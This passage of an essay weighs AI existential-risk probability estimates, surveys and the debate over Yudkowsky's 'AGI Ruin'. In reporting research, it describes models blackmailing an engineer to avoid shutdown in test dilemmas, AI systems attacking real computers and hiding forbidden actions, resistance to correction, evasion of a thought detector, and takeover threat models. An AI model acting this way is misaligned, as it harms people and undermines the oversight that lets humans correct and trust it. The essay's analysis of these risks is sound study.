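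A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* worried that readers who see a range remember the lowest number. The commenter's example was a 2017 summary by the careers group 80,000 Hours, which put the risk at 1 to 10 percent. Based on private correspondence, however, the commenter believed that more than 80 percent of specialists would have put it above 10 percent. If the commenter is right, careful authors may reassure people more than they intend. Readers can at least see how Carlsmith, the report's author, arrived at 1 percent, and reject that figure if they disagree with its assumptions.

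### Counting the same evidence twice

Readers usually see several estimates from people who know one another, and must decide how much information each one adds. This depends on each person's independent impression, which is what that person would believe from their own assessment of the arguments, before adjusting for what others think.

Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance, and three authors who also started at 5 percent now each say 50, having judged their evidence correctly. Each author's odds of catastrophe went from 1:19 to 1:1, so whatever each author learned multiplied the odds by 19.

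- If each had separate, independent evidence, the reader should multiply by 19 three times. The odds become 19³ / 19 = 361 to 1, or about 99.7 percent.
- If all three relied on the same source, the reader should multiply by 19 only once, which gives 50 percent.

The reader hears the same three statements in both cases. Their average is 50 percent, which is far too low if the evidence was independent.

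In practice, authors partly rely on one another. Suppose a second author's own reasons would have raised the probability from 5 percent to only 10. This author has also read the first author's essay, correctly combines its evidence with those reasons, and reports 68 percent. The reader should also believe 68 percent. But a reader who treats the two reports as independent evidence will count the first essay twice and arrive at about 98 percent. The second author could have prevented this by writing, "My own reasons take me to 10 percent, and adding the first essay's evidence takes me to 68."

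The best-known estimates of AI risk can't be fully independent. In his acknowledgments, Carlsmith thanks Christiano, Hubinger, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Katja Grace for their input. They don't all agree with him, but they have been reading and answering one another's arguments for years. Carlsmith also warns that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI are "heavily selected for being concerned", and says he has tried to allow for this in his probabilities. Doing so is probably sensible for deciding what to believe, but it makes it harder for readers to work out how much of his 5 percent estimate comes from the arguments.

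### What a forecaster's record can show

Readers who can't check an author's evidence can look at how the author's earlier forecasts turned out. Garfinkel did this for Yudkowsky in a 2022 post about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He was partly reacting to "Death with Dignity", in which he saw no substantial new arguments. He took its large effect on readers as a sign that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people independently of the arguments he gives for them.

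One of Garfinkel's examples was that Yudkowsky, in his late teens and early twenties, thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within a decade. Another was Yudkowsky's confidence in the 2000s that AI would go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, which Garfinkel thought unreasonable when the arguments still had large gaps. He also criticized Yudkowsky's heavy use of coherence arguments, which hold roughly that a capable agent will act as if it had one consistent set of goals. Garfinkel concluded that such cases at least offset the usual reasons for deferring to Yudkowsky, which are that he developed many of the early arguments and has probably thought about them longer than anyone.

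Garfinkel admitted in the post that he had cherry-picked the examples. After a long discussion, he published a list of things he would change:

- He had not done enough to support his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve.
- He should have explained that he used the examples that came to mind first, and that a full search might have found more favorable ones.
- He should have made clear that he was criticizing Yudkowsky's confidence in sudden progress at the time, and was not claiming that experts had since ruled it out.
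- He might drop the example of coherence arguments, because two commenters had suggested a more charitable reading.

Garfinkel still believed that Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because Garfinkel chose failures and did not count the successes. A buyer in Yudkowsky's parable should discount the clever arguer's sheet for the same reason. But Garfinkel told readers about the selection and later explained how he had made it, so they can discount his case.

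Another AI researcher objected that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky as a weather forecaster rather than as an original thinker. The researcher argued that people with clean records have mostly avoided making big claims, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. The researcher recommended deferring to Yudkowsky more than to almost anyone about which ideas deserve attention, while allowing for Yudkowsky's tendency to be overconfident.

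Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said that whether his probabilities deserve extra weight is a separate question. The first person to take an unpopular theory seriously may not be the best judge of whether it is true, because pioneers can become attached to their ideas, and some were early because they were too confident. A reader can follow both sides' advice by studying the 43 points of "AGI Ruin" because Yudkowsky is good at noticing problems that others miss, while giving his near-certainty no more weight than another researcher's 20 percent.

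The researcher also warned that scoring people on their stated beliefs favors those who have already adjusted toward the majority. If readers then defer to these people, who themselves deferred to others, the same few opinions keep circulating. Authors who publish their independent impressions will score worse, though they give readers more new information.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys give many people's estimates instead of one famous person's, but those estimates also depend on the event, the deadline and who responds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports one of the most recent surveys, a round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) held between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The organizers asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with training and a strong record in forecasting) how likely AI was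 to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at its start. The median expert answered as follows.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

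To get an overall probability from these figures, a reader also needs to estimate how likely each kind of progress is. The definition covers events far short of extinction, since 10 percent of humanity is about 800 million people. It excludes takeovers in which few people die, which are about half of the takeovers Christiano has in mind. For a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among members of the public.

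Medians also hide how much people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Professional forecasters can also get the wording wrong. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute had to revise its first report after readers spotted an error. The report had presented the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, although the question had asked people to predict other people's judgment of how AI was progressing.

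People who choose to work on AI risk, or to attend a talk about it, give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95. Some said that they considered extinction itself unlikely, or that losing power to AIs with human values wouldn't count. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook.

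*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average probability of catastrophe of 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question with an average of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. The paper attributes the difference largely to who attended, but also to changes in the question, the use of answer ranges, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

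The widely repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Katja Grace and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

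The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, responds that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human AI.

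This last result is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the median. It also makes the median less informative, because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. The survey shows that more than a few AI researchers take extinction seriously, but not that 5 percent is about right. In another survey, only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. The two findings are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation or jobs.

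Debate has not produced agreement so far. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which 169 forecasters tried to persuade each other. The AI experts finished with a median of 3 percent for extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters with 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarizes a later project with 22 participants, in which the concerned group gave 20 percent and the skeptical group 0.12 percent.

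Part of that gap came from the definition. The organizers counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. One reader who expects AI to take over objected that the economy would probably boom under the AIs, and that the definition captured only about a quarter of the catastrophes that reader feared. When the organizers asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32 percent and 1 percent. The ratio between them fell from about 170 to about 30.

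### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

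Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing resembling an AI takeover has ever happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out that a trend in deaths from AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would cover only today's technology. Astronomers can calculate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable model. A stated probability of AI catastrophe is therefore a personal judgment, or in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, "feelings dressed up as numbers".

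They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't make these judgments reliable, because ordinary scoring can't detect someone who exaggerates small risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never going below 1 percent, even when the true chance is one in a million. To be reasonably sure of telling the two apart, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will change everything are more likely to work on it, and because a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community.

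Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument, that governments owe the public reasons when they restrict what people may do, and a number without a method behind it isn't a reason. Officials may not understand the numbers as experts do. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible.

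One commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claims that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Policies that would still be good if the risk were negligible might be hopelessly inadequate if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a respectable principle, but someone who thinks companies are endangering bystanders would put the burden on the companies, and facts about forecasting can't settle that disagreement.

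AI Impacts defends its survey by arguing that a government that leaves AI alone is also acting on a guess about the risk, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than one official's unstated guess. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numbers also make forecasters accountable, because others can track who tends to be right.

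The argument that exaggeration can't be detected also applies much better to small probabilities than to near-certainty. If a forecaster gives ten independent events a 95 percent chance each, and those probabilities are right, the chance that five or fewer happen is about 1 in 16,000. So a short track record can expose the kind of overconfidence that Garfinkel attributes to Yudkowsky, but it can't show whether a forecaster's 1 percent should have been one in a million. Readers would still have to decide whether someone who was overconfident about nanotechnology is also overconfident about AI.

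Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, wants experts to report their ignorance separately. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls the guaranteed share (1/6) "belief" and the largest share the evidence allows (4/6) "plausibility". Someone might guess from the visible faces that the chance of a star is 1/3, but that single number doesn't show the range.

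On this approach, two experts who both say 25 percent may mean different things. One has evidence on every side and finds that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The other has almost no evidence and puts 0.1 percent of their confidence on catastrophe, 0.3 percent on safety and 99.6 percent on "I don't know". A senator might ask the first expert for policies and give the second a research grant. In the discussion of Christiano's figures, one researcher did something similar by setting aside 33 percent for outcomes that fit none of their categories. Experts may find it no easier to quantify their ignorance than the chance of catastrophe, but an interviewer could easily ask Lohn's two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

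Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check within a few years. LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these mathematical problems in September 2026, less than a year after the panel's paper came out. It would take more early results like this to prove that the experts generally underestimate the pace of AI progress.

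After AI reaches a milestone, much more would still have to happen before it could cause human extinction. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who discusses the same result in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), accepts that many of AI's recent proofs are correct. He doubts that AI will soon invent new theories or keep improving itself without human help, so he considers confident predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible. Someone who expects AI to take over its own development could see the same proofs as a warning.

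## Whether mixing harms argument among researchers

"AGI Ruin" combines technical points with near-certainty about extinction, talk of burning GPUs and the judgment that the alignment field was getting nowhere. If this mixture harms argument among researchers, the responses from alignment researchers should show it. They might have quarreled about the tone and ignored the reasoning, or not responded at all.

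### Christiano's reply

Two weeks later, Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which begins with a list of 19 agreements. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that there may be no clear warning beforehand. He accepts that training a model to maximize a reward doesn't generally make reward the model's goal, which is close to Yudkowsky's point 16. He also accepts a milder version of point 38, one of Yudkowsky's harshest, agreeing that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties because researchers drift toward tractable problems.

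Christiano then gives 27 disagreements, "mostly stated without argument". One of the most important is about the first critical try. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right the first time they run a system that could kill everyone. He rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he says Yudkowsky often slides between the two claims. In his view, researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures and theoretical questions they can't yet answer, so they have plenty to work on. But a company can build a valuable product without solving alignment, so nothing forces anyone to solve it in time. Christiano concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science much less.

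He also considers human evolution a weak analogy for training a neural network, because people can deliberately shape the training. He prefers to compare it to animal breeding. If somebody had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the full present range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans had carefully kept the program running, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far above human level. This conclusion is tentative and comes from a thought experiment, but it gives readers a specific reason to doubt the main evidence for point 16.

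Some of Christiano's complaints are about how "AGI Ruin" is written. Yudkowsky argues that people can't use AI systems to keep one another in check. Christiano says this argument requires two claims: that the systems would cooperate against humans, and that the behavior people can select for in training wouldn't work as a check. He thinks Yudkowsky hides the need for both by jumping back and forth between them. He also thinks many of Yudkowsky's considerations are good and clearly argued, but that the assertions built on them are far too confident. He might have sympathized with the pessimism about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, if Yudkowsky had expressed it with moderate confidence.

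Christiano is harshest about point 41, where Yudkowsky takes the fact that nobody else wrote such a list as a sign that nobody else could. Christiano replies that the list is mostly "rhetoric or pedagogy" and that other people had no reason to prioritize writing one. He says more careful arguments about more important difficulties were already available, for example in a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. One difficulty is that an AI can tamper with the sensors people use to judge its work. Christiano lists ten such difficulties from memory. He thinks about half overlap with Yudkowsky's 20 or so technical ones, and the other half are if anything more important.

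Christiano founded ARC and co-wrote the report, so he is comparing Yudkowsky's work with his own. But anyone can compare the two lists, and even a partial overlap refutes the idea that only Yudkowsky could see these problems.

The reply is also a mixed essay, and Christiano says he wrote it in the same rambling style as "AGI Ruin". He says there is a good chance of disaster and puts the odds at about 50-50 that training AI to imitate human thought will be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. He calls plans for an AI developer to take over the world covertly "toxic". He also cites Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and says MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. Any objection to the mixture in "AGI Ruin" therefore applies to the reply too.

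Even so, at least one LessWrong reviewer valued the bare statements of belief. The reviewer wrote that most people working on alignment were closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky, and that the reply had shown this to outsiders who imagined a united "safety" camp facing a camp of optimists. The reviewer concluded that just stating one's beliefs can make a useful post "even without much justification". Christiano's warning that he mostly isn't arguing also helps readers. They can take his view that checking a plan is much easier than inventing one as a leading researcher's belief, and look elsewhere for the proof.

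The form also allowed for correction. One of Christiano's disagreements originally claimed that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they understood much of the world better than people do. A commenter who agreed with most of the reply doubted this. Christiano conceded that the claim was wrong, and the post now shows it as retracted.

### How eight people at DeepMind rated the list

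For *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022, eight members of the team said how far they agreed with each of Yudkowsky's 43 points and added anonymous comments. The post highlights the points that drew the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most divided responses.

| Part of the list | Most agreement | Most division | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
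| Humanity's situation (1–9) | AI won't stop at the human level (1); an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2); abilities spread to tasks nobody wanted (8) | The world can't just decide not to build AGI (4); weak AI isn't enough (5); no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe (7); the builders must run a dangerous system (9) | A pivotal act is necessary (6) |
| Technical difficulties (10–36) | Some problems appear only in dangerous settings (14); training on a goal doesn't instill it (16); no reliable signal shows that an output is aligned (18); accepting correction conflicts with pursuing goals (23); AI has options people can't foresee (28); human operators are a weak point (36) | Points 13, 15, 17, 21, 22, 30, 32, 33 and 35, including whether abilities will jump suddenly and whether people can check powerful plans | Researchers confuse two approaches to alignment (24) |
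| People in the field (37–43) | None | The field avoids the real problems (38); core researchers must be able to write the list themselves (41); too few people understand the risks (43) | Nobody can train people to notice deadly problems unprompted (39); there is no plan (42) |

The other 14 points fell into none of these groups.

All nine points with the most agreement concern what advanced AI would be like or how hard it is to control. Of the four with the most disagreement, three concern what other people think, can learn or have planned, and the fourth concerns the pivotal act. So these readers could accept Yudkowsky's technical claims while rejecting his opinion of the field, and the insults didn't lead them to reject the whole list.

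The pivotal act framing did interfere with some answers, however. Point 30 concerns whether humans can check the output of a very capable AI. One person rejected it on the technical ground that checking is easier than inventing. Another rejected it "due to pivotal act framing", so this answer is little evidence about whether people could check such output. On points 7 and 9, respondents agreed on condition that "pivotal act" meant one sudden, powerful move. Yudkowsky could have avoided some of this by stating how powerful a plan he had in mind and asking whether people could check a plan that powerful, whatever its purpose.

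The team also found a flaw in its method. People often accepted a point as stated but disagreed about how much it adds to the danger, and many such answers ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". Suppose two people accept that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts can teach it to evade the detector. One thinks this raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 11 percent, the other from 10 to 60 percent. A single rating makes them appear to agree. The team wrote that it would have been better to collect separate scores for the statement and its implications.

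Yudkowsky's near-certainty depends on the second score. On point 26, for example, he argues that discovering that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill everyone doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger AI that isn't. One respondent mostly agreed but expected a much better outcome than Yudkowsky does, because they thought proof of such a plan in an existing prototype would transform the discussion inside AI companies and around the world.

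Comments on eight of the points pair "mostly agree" with "misleading" or, in one case, "misleadingly true". The commenter on point 27, which is about the detector, objected that Yudkowsky wrote as if the result would definitely be a deceptive model, when it might be an aligned one. The objection to point 25 was that researchers may understand models better in future than they did in 2022. In both cases the complaint is that a true statement suggests more than it establishes. We would expect such statements from a writer who wants to alarm people, but they could also result from brevity, since a short list leaves little space for qualifications. The comments are unsigned and similarly worded, so one or two people may have written nearly all of them.

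The survey covered eight members of one company's team, who can't represent alignment researchers in general and who work for a business that builds the systems Yudkowsky fears. Some rated his original wording and others rated summaries. Several comments cite Christiano's disagreements by number, so at least some respondents had read his reply first, and their ratings are not independent of it. In a later review, the organizer guessed that the team's opinions had stayed much the same or moved slightly toward disagreement, but had not repeated the survey. The organizer had hoped that other groups would run it, but knew of none that had.

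The exercise did give the team a list of questions on which its members disagreed. One was whether AI systems would become useful for alignment research before or after they became good at deception. The organizer later wrote that the team was working on basically all the research directions it had taken from the discussion. The team might have chosen the same directions anyway, but the survey shows that people can draw a research agenda from a document they consider overconfident.

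Two respondents to Yudkowsky's list noticed where he moved from explaining to persuading. One said they had often made the arguments on it that seemed correct, and saw little use in collecting them "except inasmuch as it shocks people into action". The other said that anyone who thinks catastrophe is less likely than Yudkowsky does has to disagree with point 43, on how few people understand the risks, but that he gives no argument for it that they could answer.

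### Objections that stayed private

Researchers who did not respond in public are harder to study. One of them, who later commented on Christiano's reply, had privately written a list of disagreements when "AGI Ruin" came out and was pleased to find that many matched Christiano's.

Yudkowsky, who wrote "AGI Ruin", asked why the list had been private. He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did, and recalled that the tone of discussion about AI safety had also shifted quickly once he had said that everybody was dead. In this exchange, at least, he wanted more criticism, and he urged people to talk, especially if they thought they had solutions.

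One reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" called the essay a relief because it contained no new kind of obstacle. The commenter then disputed point 19, which says that nobody knows how to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than about what its sensors report. The commenter argued that humans come to care about dogs and other people even though their genes can only supply crude rewards, so some process must be able to produce values about real objects. Someone objected that this shows only that a mind can form such values, not that a designer can choose which ones. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed about whether people could steer the process toward a goal they had picked, a much more precise question than the one Yudkowsky had posed.

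The same commenter had withheld a document about this theory in case a clumsy first version made readers immune to the idea. They estimated that it had made sense to perhaps ten people. That reason is unrelated to being intimidated by Yudkowsky, and the person with the private list may have had an equally ordinary one, such as not having finished it.

Some readers were intimidated. Soon after "AGI Ruin" appeared, one of them opened a LessWrong thread where people could ask any question about AGI safety, however basic. He had wanted to ask about several of Yudkowsky's points but had held back, partly because he finds strong personalities intimidating. Yudkowsky's personality and reputation would have had some of this effect even if he had written a purely technical paper. But he also told readers that failing to produce the same list unprompted disqualified them from core research. A technical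 paper would be unlikely to include that claim, and it can't have made it easier to ask a simple question.

On the other hand, "AGI Ruin" prompted a great deal of public argument. Besides Christiano and the DeepMind team, other people published point-by-point responses in August 2022 and January 2023. By late 2023, other posts had linked to it 158 times. A link may come with praise, criticism or only a passing mention, so the total measures attention rather than the quality of the argument. Someone who shared Christiano's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed Yudkowsky's "rhetorical oomph" for drawing people to an important subject, but was a little sad that the more attention-grabbing of the two essays seemed to be the less accurate one.

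Readers who paid close attention didn't always understand the arguments either. In December 2023, a sympathetic reviewer of Christiano's reply described Yudkowsky as a typical member of the camp that hopes to solve alignment on paper before testing it. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't expect paper solutions to work, and wants humanity to back off and make people more intelligent before trying again. The reviewer shared much of his pessimism and had studied the dispute closely, but still misunderstood his position a year and a half after he published a list of 43 points about it.

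### Taking the argument out of the essay

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a standard source for the argument for AGI ruin, preferably one that set out premises and a conclusion. His having to ask suggests that no such source was well known. Yudkowsky had given up on presenting an organized case the year before, and most people who replied to Yudkowsky had used his numbering.

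Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from April 2023, comes closer to what Chalmers wanted. It has ten reasons, and its core is an argument about plans:

1. Imagine choosing a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer.
2. Most such plans include gathering resources and removing threats, because those steps help with almost any difficult task.
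3. Humans are made of usable resources and could build a rival AI, so carrying out the plan would very probably kill them.
4. Current methods produce AI whose plans are, in the ways that matter, more like a random choice than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, since someone could accept the first three and still expect a model that has learned from billions of human sentences to make fairly human plans. Bensinger anticipates this objection and replies that a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud. Readers of "AGI Ruin" have to assemble these steps from points in different parts of the list.

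Bensinger's argument doesn't depend on a pivotal act, and he is less certain than Yudkowsky sounds. He calls the situation extremely dire but not hopeless. But he still relies on a judgment about people, that neither AI researchers nor the wider world were taking the problem seriously as of April 2023. He also declines to argue fully for his claim that AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away, because he thinks a public debate about how to build it could help people build it sooner. This strategic worry keeps part of the research argument out of public view, so skeptics can't examine it.

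"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", a 2022 paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, connects worries about misaligned AI to the way companies train models. They argue that a model could learn to deceive people for higher reward, develop goals that reach beyond its training, and seek power to achieve them. In 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung published an argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. It has four main premises: people will be able to build AI capable of this, they will build it, some of it will be misaligned, and misaligned AI will try to take control. Dung remarked that earlier warnings usually lacked systematic arguments.

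*The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) does something similar for general readers. It begins with companies building AI to outperform humans at almost all economically and militarily important tasks. It then warns that people can only shape such systems and "hope the shaping holds".

These versions show that the technical case doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's tone, or on burning GPUs. They also show that the mixture left other people to separate and connect the premises, in some cases years later. It is harder to say whether a sober version would have done better in 2022. Ngo and his co-authors published theirs that year, but they made different claims for different readers, so the two works aren't a controlled comparison.

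### What later models have shown

Christiano ended his reply by offering to make predictions against Yudkowsky on any question where their views implied different outcomes. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc, who isn't an alignment researcher, compared both essays with four years of progress and concluded that Christiano had done better. Christiano had expected AI to learn skills from small tasks with quick feedback, then combine them on impressive projects in large collaborations that at first included many humans. By lc's account, this is how companies train and use models now. Yudkowsky had dismissed the hope that abilities learned in millions of safe practice runs could be used to save the world. lc also thought AI had improved gradually. He noted that current agents generally accept new instructions halfway through a task, although Yudkowsky's point 23 suggests that capable systems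 would resist correction.

lc's main complaint was about phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which make a point sound like a forecast without saying when it applies. A DeepMind respondent had written much the same in 2022, that "sufficiently high" was doing a lot of the work in point 2.

Several commenters objected that lc was reading too much into today's systems. One noted that Christiano's record also had misses. He had apparently lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he now gave only a 40 percent chance to the slow takeoff he had defined years before, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Another commenter argued that risk might stay near zero while AI abilities rise steadily, then climb steeply once a model can fool its tests. If so, four years without disaster would look the same whether Yudkowsky was right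 or wrong, and he can't count them in his favor either.

Researchers have begun to test some of the technical dispute by experiment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behavior carries over from one kind of situation to another, the subject of point 10. They put older versions of Anthropic's model Claude into fictional dilemmas where the AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

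- They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. Its rate of bad behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent.
- When the examples included more of the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them brought it down to about 1 percent.
- They then used conversations in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

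The first result supports Yudkowsky, since a model can be trained on thousands of correct actions and learn little from them. Training directly on such dilemmas also failed to improve behavior on separate audits, so the original test would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on it. The advice result supports Christiano, since researchers found a failure in a weak system, experimented, and discovered a method that also worked in situations quite unlike the training. But the models weren't powerful enough to take over the world, and Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved.

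Li, Wichers and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. So, as Yudkowsky feared, examples of good behavior don't determine what a model will value. But the documents also gave the researchers a way to influence the result, and Yudkowsky claims in point 17 that nobody has a general method for doing this.

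Later in the year, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave worse news in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Like Pachocki at OpenAI, he worries that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's written reasoning. These failures happened in practice, and companies could study them because nobody died.

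The record on point 25, that nobody knows what is going on inside the models, is similarly mixed. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but over the past year it has concentrated on research that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither change proves that full understanding is impossible, and Lindsey presents his team's as a response to urgent needs. Still, two leading teams have moved away from a goal that Christiano thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about.

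Christiano's claim that AI would help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous has stronger support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours on the same benchmarks. But the agents had a score to improve. Yudkowsky worries about harder tasks, such as eliciting latent knowledge, where Chen and colleagues say flawed human judgment could let an AI researcher's mistakes pass unnoticed.

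Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, takes a position close to Christiano's. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, Shah thinks some risk remains that good behavior won't carry over once AI can actually take over, but that researchers can already work by trial and error on supervising superhuman systems and understanding how they work internally. In the transcript in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says his team usually plans three months to five years ahead and doesn't try to foresee every problem. He and Wiblin also discuss why success with current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones, so experiments on today's systems can only partly settle how large the remaining risk is.

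In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

In the discussion of lc's post, lc and a critic also had an unusually concrete disagreement about point 8, the claim that an AI trained for useful tasks will readily become good at unwanted ones. lc thought this had turned out to be wrong, because companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills and those skills improve much faster than the rest. The critic replied that nobody can push one skill far without improving the others, and that the models are best at software and AI research, where progress is most dangerous. They agreed it would help settle the question if someone at an AI company said how much training on software tasks improves performance on everything else. lc was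 sure the companies had measured this. The critic was happy to hear from their employees but warned that they are usually tight-lipped.

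## Whether persuasion costs researchers the trust of outsiders

Alignment researchers could read "AGI Ruin", ignore the insults and dispute its technical points one by one. A senator or a voter usually can't do that, and has to decide how far to trust the author. If trying to persuade people makes authors less trusted, they will lose the most credibility with the readers who depend on them most. Social scientists have tested fairly directly whether persuasion reduces trust in climate scientists and in one scientific journal, but the experiments on AI warnings mostly measure something else.

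### Climate scientists who call for action

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of Dr. Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. Depending on the version, Wilson only described new evidence, discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, or backed a specific policy. One of Kotcher's co-authors describes the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. People found Wilson as credible when he called for action as when he described evidence, and he kept his credibility when he argued for cutting carbon emissions at coal-fired power plants. He lost some only when he called for more nuclear plants.

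The co-author concludes that scientists should be careful about promoting specific, unpopular policies. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on a single policy, and because the experiment tested several versions, one could have scored low by chance. The test was also mild, since participants saw only a short post, not the interview, and rated everything Wilson wrote as more scientific than political.

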